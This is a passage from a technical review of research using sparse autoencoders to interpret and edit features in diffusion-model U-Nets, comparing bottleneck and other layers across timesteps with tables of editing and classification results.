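He and colleagues describe a dictionary of 16,384 features in their appendix, a 32-fold expansion from 512 numbers, but use 65,536 features, a 128-fold expansion, in their main experiments. The table shows four of the six sizes they compared on celebrity faces. The last column, calculated from the published percentages, is the number of features whose average strength exceeds a fixed threshold.

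| Features | Mean squared error | Cosine similarity | Share above threshold | Number above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.093 | 0.965 | 6.3% | 518 |
| 16,384 | 0.054 | 0.980 | 3.5% | 580 |
| 65,536 | 0.019 | 0.993 | 1.1% | 708 |
| 262,144 | 0.0056 | 0.998 | 0.39% | 1,022 |

Reconstruction is good at all four sizes and improves as the dictionary grows. He and colleagues take the falling percentage of features above the threshold as a sign of increasing sparsity, but it falls mostly because the dictionary grew 32-fold while the number of features above the threshold only doubled. A feature below the threshold may be active rarely, as intended, or it may be dead, and one can't tell which from an average. The measure also doesn't count how many features are active in any one cell, which is what sparsity usually means.

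On FFHQ, a second collection of faces, the 65,536-feature dictionary with the same penalty has a reported error of 0.369, about 19 times higher. The error at half that penalty is 0.277, while the errors at the five weakest penalties are between 0.020 and 0.024. The two high values are probably misprints, ten times too large, because the cosine similarity only fell from 0.994 to 0.987 and 0.986.

### Tying features to concepts

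To connect features with a concept such as smiling, He and colleagues freeze the autoencoder and train a linear map from the feature strengths to a bottleneck shift:

$$\Delta h=W_\Delta z+b_\Delta$$

Training uses almost the same supervision as Asyrp, a pair of phrases with CLIP and pixel losses, and takes 1,000 real images per concept. The method then ranks the features by the size of their weights in $W_\Delta$, keeps the top one, and multiplies its strength $z_i$ by a factor $\alpha$. In each cell, the edit adds $\alpha z_i w_i$, where $w_i$ is the feature's column in $W_\Delta$.

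This column is a new vector learned from CLIP, not the autoencoder's own decoder column. The autoencoder determines where in the grid the edit applies and how strongly, but $W_\Delta$ determines what the edit changes. A successful smile edit therefore does not show that the autoencoder had learned a smile direction. Shi and colleagues test their features more directly by editing with the decoder columns themselves.

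CASL is also similar in structure to Asyrp. Asyrp's network $f_t$ has two layers, which it applies to each cell separately. CASL's encoder and $W_\Delta$ form the same kind of network, except that the first layer comes from the autoencoder, is much wider and stays fixed while the second is trained using CLIP. Training $f_t$ as usual and then keeping only its most important hidden unit would be a useful control, because it would separate the benefit of the autoencoder from the benefit of using a single unit.

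He and colleagues used a simple linear classifier to test how well the selected features detect an attribute. The test set was balanced, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Attribute | Top feature | Top 4 | Top 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 67% | 85% | 99% |
| Big nose | 68% | 74% | 82% |
| Young | 66% | 76% | 86% |
| No beard | 76% | 85% | 93% |
| Blond hair | 68% | 84% | 94% |

The top smile feature misclassifies a third of the faces, so it is a poor smile detector on its own. Sixteen features together are almost perfect, which suggests that the dictionary spreads a smile over many features, much as it spread gender in the P2 model. For editing, though, a single feature worked best. As $\alpha$ rose, the ratio of wanted to unwanted change stayed about the same with one feature but fell with two or more. The factors were large, 128 for smiling and 64 for a big nose, perhaps because training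 had distributed the shift over many columns of $W_\Delta$.

### Editing results against Asyrp

The main comparison uses 32 celebrity photographs per attribute and only the top feature. Each cell of the table lists the Asyrp score first, then the CASL score. The precision ratio, on which Asyrp scored 3.2 for smiling, is the wanted change divided by the average unwanted change. The last column shows how much higher the edited image's CLIP similarity to the target description is than that of an unedited reconstruction.

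| Attribute | Precision ratio | Identity similarity | LPIPS distance | Gain in CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.20 / 4.47 | 0.24 / 0.57 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.066 / 0.066 |
| Big nose | 0.94 / 1.06 | 0.46 / 0.76 | 0.28 / 0.19 | 0.033 / 0.019 |
| Young | 1.69 / 1.82 | 0.31 / 0.39 | 0.34 / 0.31 | 0.098 / 0.093 |
| Beard | 1.74 / 2.16 | 0.29 / 0.56 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.094 / 0.099 |
| Blond hair | 1.17 / 1.39 | 0.41 / 0.69 | 0.30 / 0.22 | 0.043 / 0.027 |

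CASL scores best on precision, identity and LPIPS for all five attributes. For big noses and blond hair, part of this advantage may come from weaker edits, since CASL raises CLIP similarity to the description only about 60% as much as Asyrp does. The smile and beard edits are fairer comparisons because both methods raise it by about the same amount, and CASL still preserves identity much better.

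The precision ratio is less reliable. He et al. recalculated it with three other attribute classifiers, and CASL lost its lead on smiling each time to SwiftEdit, a one-step text-guided editing method. Asyrp also scored higher than CASL with two of the three. They advise comparing only ratios computed with the same classifier.

He and colleagues also trained the Asyrp baseline on only 100 images, compared with the 1,000 that Kwon and colleagues had used and that CASL used for its linear map. Two of the other baselines, Concept Sliders and MasaCtrl, ran on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so their scores reflect a different generator as well as a different editing method. Concept Sliders still preserved identity better than CASL when making people look younger (0.65 against 0.39).

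According to the paper's main text, CASL applies its shift once during sampling, but according to the appendix, it applies the shift at each of about 50 steps, using Asyrp's asymmetric update. If the appendix is right, the result does not add to the evidence from Ijishakin and colleagues that editing at one timestep is enough.

CASL also beat Asyrp on churches and dogs. In all eight edits, such as making a church Gothic or a dog sleepy, CASL had both a higher CLIP similarity to the target and a lower LPIPS distance from the original, so weaker edits cannot explain its advantage. For the Gothic church, CLIP similarity was 0.172 for CASL and 0.158 for Asyrp, and LPIPS distance was 0.247 for CASL and 0.302 for Asyrp.

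### What labels add and what they cost

Without labels, someone has to inspect thousands of features and guess what each one means. The images in which a feature is strongest often have several things in common. For example, a smile changes the cheeks and eyes as well as the mouth. There may also be no feature for the concept they want. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this is common, and proposes removing the least useful features and adding new ones trained on a list of chosen concepts. In vision-language models and image generators, these changes raised the paper's interpretability score by 32.1% and its score for controlling the output by 14.5%.

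Such additions make an autoencoder more useful as a tool but weaken it as evidence about the generator. If a researcher trains a feature to represent smiling, the feature shows only that smiles can be recovered from the activations. CASL has less of this problem because it learns its features before any concept is named. But it returns a top feature for any phrase, even one the network does not represent distinctly. The best match for "smiling" might be a feature for raised cheeks, or for women if they smile more often in the training photographs. Either feature could produce CASL's 67% accuracy, even though that is well above chance.

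Successful editing doesn't show that the feature detects smiles, because the CLIP loss trained $w_i$ to produce a smile. Conversely, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) found in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* that features in text-to-image models located objects reliably, but editing through them often produced activations unlike those the network normally computes.

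Showing that smiling is a distinct feature of the bottleneck would require finding the feature before choosing the concept. For example, one group of people could describe a random sample of features from the pictures alone, as Zhang and colleagues had people do for their shifts, and a second group could check whether adding each feature's decoder column produces the described change. The evidence would be stronger if the feature also reappeared in autoencoders trained from different random initializations, because it would then depend less on a single training run.

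## How features at Stable Diffusion's bottleneck change during generation

Shi et al. and He et al. each used one dictionary for many timesteps, which makes it hard to see whether the bottleneck represents different things early and late in generation. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained separate sparse autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end of generation in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then tested how early the features predict where objects will appear, and how changing the features can still affect the image at each stage.

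### A separate dictionary for each layer and time

Tinaz and colleagues generated pictures in 50 DDIM steps and studied three cross-attention blocks, one in the shrinking half of the U-Net, one in the bottleneck and one in the expanding half. They recorded each block's update (its output minus its input) at the first step ($t=T$), halfway through ($0.5T$) and at the last step ($t=0$). The update includes what the block adds, some of it from the prompt, but not what passes through unchanged, so the features describe only part of $h_t$.

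With classifier-free guidance, Stable Diffusion runs the U-Net twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. Tinaz and colleagues recorded both runs, which makes 18 combinations of block, time and run. They trained two top-k autoencoders for each combination, one with 10 active features and one with 20. Each grid cell is a separate training example of 1,280 numbers, and each dictionary has four times that many features, or 5,120.

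Tinaz and colleagues report 200,000 training prompts in the conference paper but 1.5 million in an earlier workshop version. The reconstruction scores are identical in the two versions, so the autoencoders are probably the same and the smaller number is probably a correction.

With 20 active features, the bottleneck autoencoders for the prompted run explained 63% of the variance in the updates at the first step and 57% at the other two times, so the features leave out more than a third of the variance.

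### From features to a map of objects

To name the features, Tinaz and colleagues generated pictures from another 40,000 prompts and used a chain of vision models to list and outline the objects in each finished picture. They compared the outlines with the regions where each feature was active, using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area both regions cover divided by the area at least one covers. If the IoU was above 0.5, they added the object's name to the feature's entry. One feature's entry contains "lawn", "golf course" and "football field", and another's contains only "tree".

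The feature names come from the finished pictures, even for features at the first step, $T$, so a "tree" feature at $T$ is active where a tree will later appear.

Tinaz and colleagues then used these names to predict where objects would appear in the picture. Word2Vec, an older language model, assigns similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. The researchers represented each grid cell by the word vectors for the names of its strongest features. To predict where a church would appear, they compared the vector for "church" with each cell's vector and marked the cells that were similar enough.

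They tested this on 5,000 new prompts, predicting a region for each noun whose object appeared in the finished picture. The average IoU at the bottleneck was already about 0.26 at the first step, when the predicted clean image $P_t$ showed nothing recognisable. If two regions are the same size, an IoU of 0.26 means that about 41% of each overlaps the other. Accuracy improved until the middle of generation and then levelled off.

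DDIM is deterministic, so information about the layout must be available at the first step. The new finding is that a fairly simple procedure can extract some of it from a single layer.

It is harder to judge how much layout information the method extracts. If a field fills a third of a picture, marking the whole picture as "field" gives an IoU of 0.33. Grass is also usually at the bottom, so one can guess its position without activations. Tinaz and colleagues compare the scores across timesteps and layers, but not with such guesses. Features from the run with the empty prompt also predicted the layout at the first step, though less accurately. The only picture-specific input to that run is the starting noise, so either the noise already favours certain positions or typical layouts account for part of the score.

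The scores for the late predictions may be too low, because the reference outlines were often less accurate than the predicted regions. For one church, the region predicted at the last step left out the doors and windows, probably because those cells now had more specific features. During generation, the names within each feature's entry became more alike (average similarity rose from 0.588 at $T$ to 0.664 at 0), while the entries of different features became less alike (from 0.433 to 0.344).

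### Moving an object

A feature can predict an object's position without affecting that position, so Tinaz and colleagues changed the bottleneck features and looked at the resulting pictures. They did this in the early ($T$ to $0.6T$), middle ($0.6T$ to $0.2T$) and late ($0.2T$ to 0) stages of generation, using the autoencoder for each stage. According to the workshop version, the autoencoder trained at $T$ also worked at nearby timesteps.

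The first kind of edit tries to confine an object to one quarter of the picture. Let $C$ be the set of features whose entries contain the object's name, $f_c$ the decoder column of feature $c$, and $z_{ij}$ the feature strengths in cell $(i,j)$. In each cell of the chosen quarter, the edit adds

$$\beta\,\lVert z_{ij}\rVert\sum_{c\in C} f_c$$

to the block's update, where $\beta$ sets the strength. In all other cells, it subtracts each $f_c$ once. As in the edits by Shi and colleagues, adding a difference preserves whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

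The test used ten objects, such as a dog, a book and a banana, and a separate segmentation model located each one. An edit succeeded if the object's centre was in the chosen quarter, which happens 25% of the time by chance. The success rate was 80% for early edits, 35% for middle ones and 23% for late ones. Middle edits mostly distorted the picture. In one case, the edit turned a teacup in the chosen quarter into a book but left the original large book where it was.

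The early edits required a $\beta$ of 4,000, compared with 400 in the middle stage and 1,000 in the late one. By the formula, a value this large pushes the activations far outside their usual range. Tinaz and colleagues suggest that the edit has to be this strong because the skip connections and the run with the empty prompt carry information past it. The result shows that the bottleneck can control layout early on, but it doesn't show that the network normally places objects through small changes in these features.

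### Changing the style

The second kind of edit adds one feature's direction to every cell. Tinaz and colleagues chose features at $0.5T$ that were associated with cartoons, paintings and beach scenes. They edited pictures from 1,000 prompts and counted an edit as a success if it raised the picture's CLIP similarity to the names in the feature's entry by any amount. The table shows these results next to those for layout.

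| Stage | Layout prediction at the bottleneck | Object moved as intended | Style edit counted as a success | Gain in CLIP similarity | LPIPS distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | IoU about 0.26 | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | Has levelled off | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Late | About the same as middle | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

The success rate is a lenient measure because it counts any rise in similarity. Late edits succeeded 78% of the time, although they changed only fine texture. The size of the gain is more informative, and it was about three times as large in the middle stage as in the others. Early edits changed the pictures most, but they rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style. The same pattern held across a wide range of edit strengths.

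The way features were chosen favours the middle stage in this comparison. Tinaz and colleagues chose the features at $0.5T$ partly by looking at pictures, then found counterparts for the other stages by comparing the names in the features' entries. Most of these names refer to objects, so they are a poor guide to style. In the workshop version, however, the researchers also chose early features by eye, including ones for comic-book covers and game art. Edits with these features gave pictures similar patterns of lines and edges, but no consistent artistic style. The late edits were also at a disadvantage because they ran for about 10 steps instead of 20.

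Another experiment suggests that style is decided early. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) started generation with a plain prompt and later switched to one that also named a concept. They then used a vision-language model to check whether the concept appeared in the finished picture. Across five text-to-image models, including two versions of Stable Diffusion with a U-Net, style, weather and season had to be added to the prompt early to appear in the picture, while attributes such as age could be added somewhat later.

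One experiment changed the prompt, which affects the whole network for all the remaining steps, whereas Tinaz and colleagues adjusted one feature at a strength they had tuned. That adjustment might still produce a cartoon look after changing the prompt no longer works. A small gain in CLIP similarity is also easier to achieve than getting a vision-language model to classify the picture as a painting. The edits in the middle stage therefore show that style can still change then, but not that the model normally determines it at that stage.

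### Why the most readable features control the least

The bottleneck features predict layout best late in generation, when editing them no longer changes it. A late "dog" feature can accurately mark where the dog is, but editing it won't move the dog because the noisy code $x_t$ already contains most of the picture, and the skip connections carry it to the output regardless of changes at the bottleneck. Early in generation, the features predict layout less well, but editing them can still change the noisy code before the layout settles.

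Tinaz and colleagues found features that were active roughly evenly across the whole image at all three timesteps, and suggest that these represent style or setting. But only edits made in the middle of generation clearly changed the style. So here too, finding a feature that goes with a style at some timestep doesn't show that editing it can control the style at that timestep.

### Removing what the previous timestep already predicts

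Separate autoencoders have separate dictionaries, so the cartoon feature at $0.5T$ has no guaranteed counterpart at $T$. An obvious alternative is to train one autoencoder on the whole path of activations across the timesteps. But neighbouring activations are so similar that it would spend much of its dictionary on content that merely carries over from one timestep to the next. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* proposes a method called ReSAE, which removes the predictable part first:

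1. Record the update of the bottleneck's cross-attention block at six timesteps, and scale the values at each timestep. Call the result for one grid cell $a_0,\dots,a_5$, from the noisiest timestep to the cleanest.
2. For each pair of neighbouring timesteps, fit a linear prediction of the later activation from the earlier one.
3. Keep $a_0$, and replace each later activation by the remainder that the prediction misses, $r_i=a_i-(W_ia_{i-1}+b_i)$.
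4. Join $a_0,r_1,\dots,r_5$ into one list of 7,680 numbers, scale each part again, and train a single autoencoder on these lists.

Suppose the activation is a single number with the values 10, 13 and 11.4 at three timesteps, and the fitted prediction is 0.8 times the previous value. The prediction for the second timestep is 8, so the remainder is 5. The prediction for the third is $0.8\times13=10.4$, which leaves a remainder of 1. The autoencoder therefore receives $(10,5,1)$.

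The original path is the sum of three parts: $(10,8,6.4)$, which is present from the start and fades; $(0,5,4)$, which enters at the second timestep; and $(0,0,1)$, which enters at the last. An autoencoder trained on the original values needs a feature that spans two timesteps to represent the second part. ReSAE represents that part as $(0,5,0)$, because the linear prediction supplies the 4. Running the prediction forwards recovers the full path of any feature.

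Errors also carry forward to later timesteps. If the autoencoder reconstructs the second number as 4 instead of 5, the rebuilt path is 10, 12 and $0.8\times12+1=10.6$. The error of 1 at the second timestep causes an error of 0.8 at the third.

The experiment used 50,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The dictionary has 3,840 features, of which about 50 are active per path. The linear predictions explained 67% of the variance of the five later activations, compared with 57% for assuming that the scaled activation stays the same. Much of what the bottleneck block adds is therefore predictable from what it added ten steps earlier.

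### Finding when a change entered

To test whether the features contain information about when a change happens, the researchers started generation with one prompt, such as one for a cat, and switched to another, such as one for a tiger, at one of four steps. They did this for 290 pairs of prompts, then used a linear classifier to identify the step from the difference between the feature strengths with and without the switch. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

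| | ReSAE | One autoencoder on whole paths, nothing removed | Separate autoencoders for the remainders at each timestep | One dictionary applied to each timestep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with all features | 45% | 31% | 63% | 35% |
| Accuracy with five features | 40% | 33% | 42% | 32% |
| Explained variance, activations | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Explained variance, remainders | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

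When the classifier can use all the features, it identifies the step best with the separate autoencoders, partly because each of their features belongs to a single timestep, so which features changed already indicates the time. With only five features, their difference from ReSAE is within the margin of error. ReSAE's advantage is that one feature spans the whole path, so nobody has to match features between dictionaries. In edits that pushed pictures towards a new prompt, there was no clear difference between ReSAE and separate autoencoders with a similar number of active features.

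These separate autoencoders also differ from those of Tinaz and colleagues because they are trained on the remainders in most of the comparisons. When trained on the activations themselves, the separate autoencoders explained almost none of the remainders unless several hundred features were active per path.

ReSAE's clearest gain is over the single autoencoder trained on whole paths without removing the linear predictions. A feature's time profile measures how much the feature changes at each of the five transitions between timesteps, beyond the change predicted linearly. For 64% of ReSAE's features, at least three fifths of the profile fell on one transition, compared with 4% for the other autoencoder. This measure favors ReSAE because it uses the same linear predictions as ReSAE's training. When the researchers measured plain differences between timesteps instead, the figures were 59%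 for ReSAE and 37% for the other autoencoder.

The profiles also made it possible to find, without a classifier, the step at which a change occurred. The five features that changed most indicated the right step in 60% of cases for ReSAE and 25% for the other autoencoder, but they did not show what kind of edit the new prompt had made. The researchers trained only one model per design, so it is unclear how much these scores would vary between training runs.

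### Whether a direction means the same at every timestep

In 2022, Kwon and colleagues found that one averaged smile vector worked about as well as a separate shift for each timestep, and they described shifts in h-space as "roughly consistent across different timesteps". Zhang and colleagues found the same in two example edits of a face photograph, using directions learned without labels.

Both tests add the vector throughout an interval, so they show that one vector is enough for the interval, but not that it has the same effect at each step. For example, if a smile vector worked only during the first 100 of 500 steps, adding it at all 500 would still produce a smile. A more direct test would add the same vector in several short windows, one window per picture, and compare the results. The smile edit also stopped about halfway through generation, so it provides no evidence about the second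 half.

Tinaz and colleagues' results count against the stronger claim that a direction has the same effect at every timestep, at least in Stable Diffusion. Adding a cartoon feature rearranged the picture early in generation, changed its look in the middle and altered only fine texture at the end. However, they took the direction from a different autoencoder at each stage, so they did not test one fixed vector. The cartoon feature is number 1722 of 5,120 in all three autoencoders, which would be very unlikely if they had started from unrelated random weights. The autoencoders probably shared their starting weights, and the three directions may be similar, but Tinaz and colleagues did not report comparing them.

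A direction can also lose its effect during generation without changing its meaning. In the ReSAE experiment, the main change in the pattern of bottleneck activations came after the first 10 to 15 of the 50 steps. From then on, the activations differed mostly in scale. A late activation can therefore resemble one from the middle of generation even though much less of the picture can still change.

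The features that represent a concept also seem to change. *SharedSAE* uses one dictionary throughout generation in SDXL, so it can compare features across timesteps directly. For each concept, it compares the five most representative features at each step with those at the first step. The average overlap fell from 0.746 to 0.485 during generation in a block in the shrinking half, and it also fell in the bottleneck and two blocks of the expanding half. Some of this turnover may be noise, since lists of ten features found with different random seeds had an overlap of only 0.525, but random variation alone can't easily explain a steady fall.

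For face models, the 2022 result still supports using one averaged shift over the early part of generation. In Stable Diffusion, a feature found at one timestep needs testing at any other timestep where it will be used as a control.

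## Comparing the bottleneck with other U-Net layers

In 2022, Kwon and colleagues compared the layers of a U-Net and found the bottleneck the easiest to edit, but they judged the results by eye and used a model that doesn't take prompts. In text-to-image models, the evidence mostly favours other layers. In *One-Step is Enough* (2024), Surkov, Wendler and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on four parts of SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that makes a picture in one to four steps. The bottleneck's features changed the picture least.

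### Four blocks of SDXL Turbo

The U-Net of SDXL Turbo has 11 transformer blocks that take in the prompt through cross-attention. Surkov and colleagues deleted each block's update in turn and looked at the pictures for five prompts. They kept the four blocks that seemed to matter most:

- down.2.1, at the end of the shrinking half, affects the composition, including the size and orientation of objects.
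- mid.0, in the bottleneck, has a subtle effect that they found hard to put into words.
- up.0.0, at the start of the expanding half, adds local details.
- up.0.1, the next block, adds most of the colour and texture.

SDXL halves its grid only twice, so all four layers work on a 16 by 16 grid, with 1,280 numbers per cell. Because the bottleneck's grid is no coarser than its neighbours', the comparison can't show whether a coarse grid makes a layer easier to edit.

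In the usual U-Net layout, the output of down.2.1 goes into the bottleneck and also, through a skip connection, straight to the expanding half, so an edit there follows both routes. An edit at mid.0 passes only through the bottleneck, and the next layer combines it with unedited skip features. This may partly explain why edits at mid.0 are weaker.

Surkov and colleagues trained a separate top-k autoencoder with 5,120 features for each block. To collect the training data, they ran the model for a single step on 1.5 million captions. Each image has 256 grid cells, which gives 384 million vectors per block. They tried different numbers of active features and used 160 in the main test. This code is less sparse than those in most work on the bottleneck, which used 10 to 50 active features.

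The features also worked in four-step generation and in the ordinary SDXL model, without new training. SDXL uses classifier-free guidance, which combines the noise estimates of the prompted and the empty-prompt run:

$$\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{empty}}+w\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}-\epsilon_{\text{empty}})$$

Suppose a feature changes a run's noise estimate by $\delta$. Adding it to both runs changes the result by only $\delta$, because the difference between the runs stays the same. Adding it to the prompted run alone changes the result by $w\delta$, and also subtracting it from the other run gives $(2w-1)\delta$. With $w=5$, the three changes are $\delta$, $5\delta$ and $9\delta$. This order matches the experiments of Surkov and colleagues, where a feature for tiger stripes had no visible effect when they added it to both runs and worked best with opposite signs. An edit strength in SDXL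 is therefore not comparable with the same number in SDXL Turbo, which runs without guidance.

### Moving features from one picture to another

Surkov and colleagues built a benchmark called RIEBench to test what the features do. It tries to turn one picture into another by moving features between them:

1. Generate two pictures from the same noise, with prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same prompt with a pig.
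2. Outline the bunny and the pig with a segmentation model.
3. Score each feature by how much more it contributes inside the pig's outline than inside the bunny's.
4. Generate the bunny again, adding the features with the highest scores and, for most kinds of edit, subtracting those with the lowest.

The score in the third step is

$$\gamma_i=\frac{s_i^{\text{pig}}}{\sum_j s_j^{\text{pig}}}-\frac{s_i^{\text{bunny}}}{\sum_j s_j^{\text{bunny}}}$$

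where $s_i$ is the average strength of feature $i$ inside the outline. A feature that supplies 6% of the total strength in the pig and 1% in the bunny scores 0.05.

The prompts come from an existing editing benchmark and cover nine kinds of edit, such as changing an object, a pose or the style. Surkov and colleagues took the first 50 examples of each kind and kept the 296 in which both pictures showed the intended content and the outlines were correct. For each edit, they measured the edited picture's CLIP similarity to the new prompt and its LPIPS distance from the original. Moving more features raises both, so methods should be compared by how much similarity they gain for a given LPIPS distance.

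They compared the features with two simpler methods. One moves individual neurons, and each block has 51,200 of them. The other, activation steering, adds the block's whole update for the pig and subtracts its whole update for the bunny.

In eight of the nine categories, features gave a higher CLIP similarity than neurons or steering at the same LPIPS distance. The exception was deleting an object, where the object often reappeared elsewhere in the picture.

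Yet plain steering was also "highly effective", and the two methods are closely related. Moving every feature at its original strength moves the whole update, except for what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. In the results, the two methods converged as the number of features grew. The autoencoder lets one move only a few features, which matters when an edit should be partial or precise. For replacing a bunny with a pig, steering achieves much the same result without training an autoencoder on 384 million vectors.

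### The weak bottleneck block

Surkov and colleagues then counted which blocks the selected features came from. Most features for changes of colour, material, background and style came from up.0.1, while up.0.0 supplied the most for the other categories. Few came from mid.0, and the researchers conclude that this block "does not have a high causal impact on the generation".

The count alone cannot establish that, because the score depends on how active the features are, not on how they change the picture. It also favours blocks that concentrate their activity. If one block represents the pig with two features that each supply 5% of the strength, and another uses ten features at 1% each, the first block's two features rank above all ten of the other's. For example, RIEBench also rarely selected features from down.2.1, which surprised Surkov and colleagues because those features had strong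 effects in their manual tests.

More direct evidence is in the paper's appendix. In one test, they strengthened a feature in pictures where it was already active, by adding ten times its current contribution, and measured how much the pixels changed. The table gives the average change per pixel, summed over the three colour values, so the maximum is 765. (The published caption swaps "inside" and "outside", but the text makes the intended order clear.)

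| | down.2.1 | mid.0 | up.0.0 | up.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change inside the feature's region | 129 | 60 | 89 | 99 |
| Change outside it | 106 | 30 | 37 | 35 |
| Variance explained with 10 active features | 74% | 59% | 64% | 67% |
| LPIPS distance after replacing the update by its reconstruction | 0.258 | 0.163 | 0.162 | 0.145 |
| CLIP similarity between pictures that share a feature | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

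Features at mid.0 have the smallest effect, about half to two thirds of that in the other blocks, which is weak but not negligible. Each edit also scales with the feature's strength, so blocks with small updates receive smaller edits. A fairer comparison would make each edit the same fraction of the activation's length.

The autoencoder also performs worst at mid.0, where it misses 41% of the variance. Replacing the block's update with the autoencoder's reconstruction changed the picture about as much at mid.0 as at up.0.0, and more than at up.0.1. The information the features miss at the bottleneck therefore affects the picture, and the block probably has more influence than edits with these features show.

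Many features at mid.0 are nonetheless interpretable. Some are active on the lower right part of faces, on people in the background or along the left edge of the main object. Pictures that activate the same feature resemble one another more than random pictures do (0.70 against 0.57). But single neurons at mid.0 reach 0.67, so features improve on them by only 0.03, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 in the other blocks. Tinaz and colleagues found a similar gap, late in generation, between how well features can be interpreted and how well they control the image.

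### An experiment that could settle it

These results seem to conflict with the bottleneck edits in face models, but the experiments differ in several ways. One possible explanation is that Surkov and colleagues studied the block's update, while earlier work used the whole bottleneck activation. Both methods can still change the same activation, because a block's output is its input plus its update, so adding a vector to the update also adds it to the output.

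The methods differ in the directions they push along. The autoencoder at mid.0 learns only from what this block adds. If the downsampling half of the U-Net has already represented the pig, that information passes through mid.0 unchanged, and the autoencoder needs no feature for it. Haas and colleagues compute their principal components and mean differences from the whole activation, while Kwon and colleagues trained their shifts based on how they changed the image.

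The weak effect could also be due to the model, because the prompt in SDXL Turbo can bypass the bottleneck, while the face models have no prompt. Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues found that swapping the whole bottleneck activation in Stable Diffusion 2 hardly changed the picture, which suggests that the choice of update features is not the only reason. The tasks also differ, since one turns a bunny into a pig and the other makes a face smile.

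An experiment in SDXL Turbo could separate these explanations by attempting the same edits at each of the four blocks with three kinds of direction: features of the update, features of the whole activation, and shifts trained as in Asyrp. Each direction would be scaled to the same length relative to the activation. If only the update features failed at mid.0, the choice of directions would explain the conflict. If only the trained shifts worked, the bottleneck could control the picture, but its usual activity would be a poor guide to which directions do so. If all three failed, the model or the task would be the likelier cause.

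The next step would be to repeat the comparison on a face model, with smiles as the target in both models. To test whether the prompt makes the bottleneck dispensable, one could also give the blocks after mid.0 in SDXL Turbo an empty prompt. If those blocks had been restoring the original content from the text, an edit at the bottleneck should then become stronger.

### Coarse and fine classes

Besides testing control through editing, researchers can compare layers by what a classifier or an autoencoder can read from them. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) did this with real photographs. They added a little noise to the photographs, ran them through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an empty prompt, and recorded the activations of the bottleneck and several stages in the expanding half. They left out the shrinking half because the skip connections pass its features to the expanding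 half anyway.

They averaged each layer's activations over the grid and trained top-k autoencoders with 32 active features. For each of the 1,000 most active features, they took the ten photographs that activated it most and computed the standard deviation of their class numbers. A low value means the photographs mostly belong to the same class.

| Layer | Pet breeds | Caltech-101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
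| Bottleneck | 9.48 | 9.35 | 25.35 |
| First expanding stage | 9.90 | 15.65 | 29.10 |
| Second expanding stage | 8.59 | 21.33 | 34.30 |
| Third expanding stage | 9.67 | 25.61 | 36.38 |

The bottleneck has the purest features by a wide margin on Caltech-101, which contains objects as different in shape as sailing ships and elephants. For pet breeds, which differ in finer ways, the second expanding stage has the purest features. In the example pictures, bottleneck features group animals in a similar position or pose, second-stage features group animals of the same breed, and third-stage features respond to textures such as grass.

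The measure is crude, however, because it depends on class numbers, which are only labels. Mixing classes 1 and 2 gives a much lower score than mixing classes 1 and 37, although it is no better. Because ImageNet numbers related classes consecutively, a feature that responds to dogs in general also gets a low score. Ten photographs drawn at random from the 37 pet breeds would score about 10, so the best layer's 8.59 is only modestly better than chance. The differences between the layers are also small.

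GPT-4o, a vision-language model, also ranked the second expanding stage first for the pet photographs, but it ranked the other three layers in the opposite order. It rated 47% of the features it examined in the second expanding stage as fine-grained, compared with 33% in the first, 28% in the third and 25% at the bottleneck. Kim and colleagues caution that these ratings are noisy and depend strongly on the wording of the instructions.

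The classification results are clearer. The table shows how accurately a small convolutional network trained on each layer's activations recognises the breed, for three generators at two noise levels. All three generators have a U-Net, but DeepFloyd IF works on pixels instead of a compressed representation.

| Generator | Timestep | Bottleneck | Second expanding stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 25 | 70.0% | 88.6% |
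| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 200 | 68.0% | 86.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 25 | 56.8% | 84.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 200 | 56.2% | 81.8% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 25 | 61.2% | 84.1% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 200 | 54.1% | 76.1% |

The second expanding stage was more accurate by 19 to 28 percentage points. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 it also gave the highest accuracy on aircraft models and on Caltech-101, although the bottleneck was much closer on Caltech-101. So even for coarse classes, where the bottleneck's autoencoder features were the purest, a classifier with access to the whole grid could be more accurate with a later layer.

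Some of this advantage comes from the setup. The later stage includes skip features that never passed through the bottleneck, and its finer grid gives the classifier more numbers to work with. The result shows where breed information is easiest to read, but not that the bottleneck has lost it. The bottleneck's 70% accuracy across 37 breeds is still far above the 3% expected from guessing.

These photographs are also much less noisy than images are when most bottleneck edits begin. On Caltech-101, the spread of class numbers at the bottleneck was lowest at $t=200$ (8.17) and about twice as high at $t=500$ (16.65), which is close to the timestep where Kwon and colleagues' smile edit ended. Kim and colleagues did not test any edits, and the layers that are easiest to read in a nearly finished picture may not be the best ones to edit early in generation.

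### Removing styles and objects after the bottleneck

Concept removal is a more practical test of layer choice. The aim is to stop a generator from showing something, such as nudity or an artist's style, even when a user requests it, without changing other images. A good layer for this has features that control the concept and little else.

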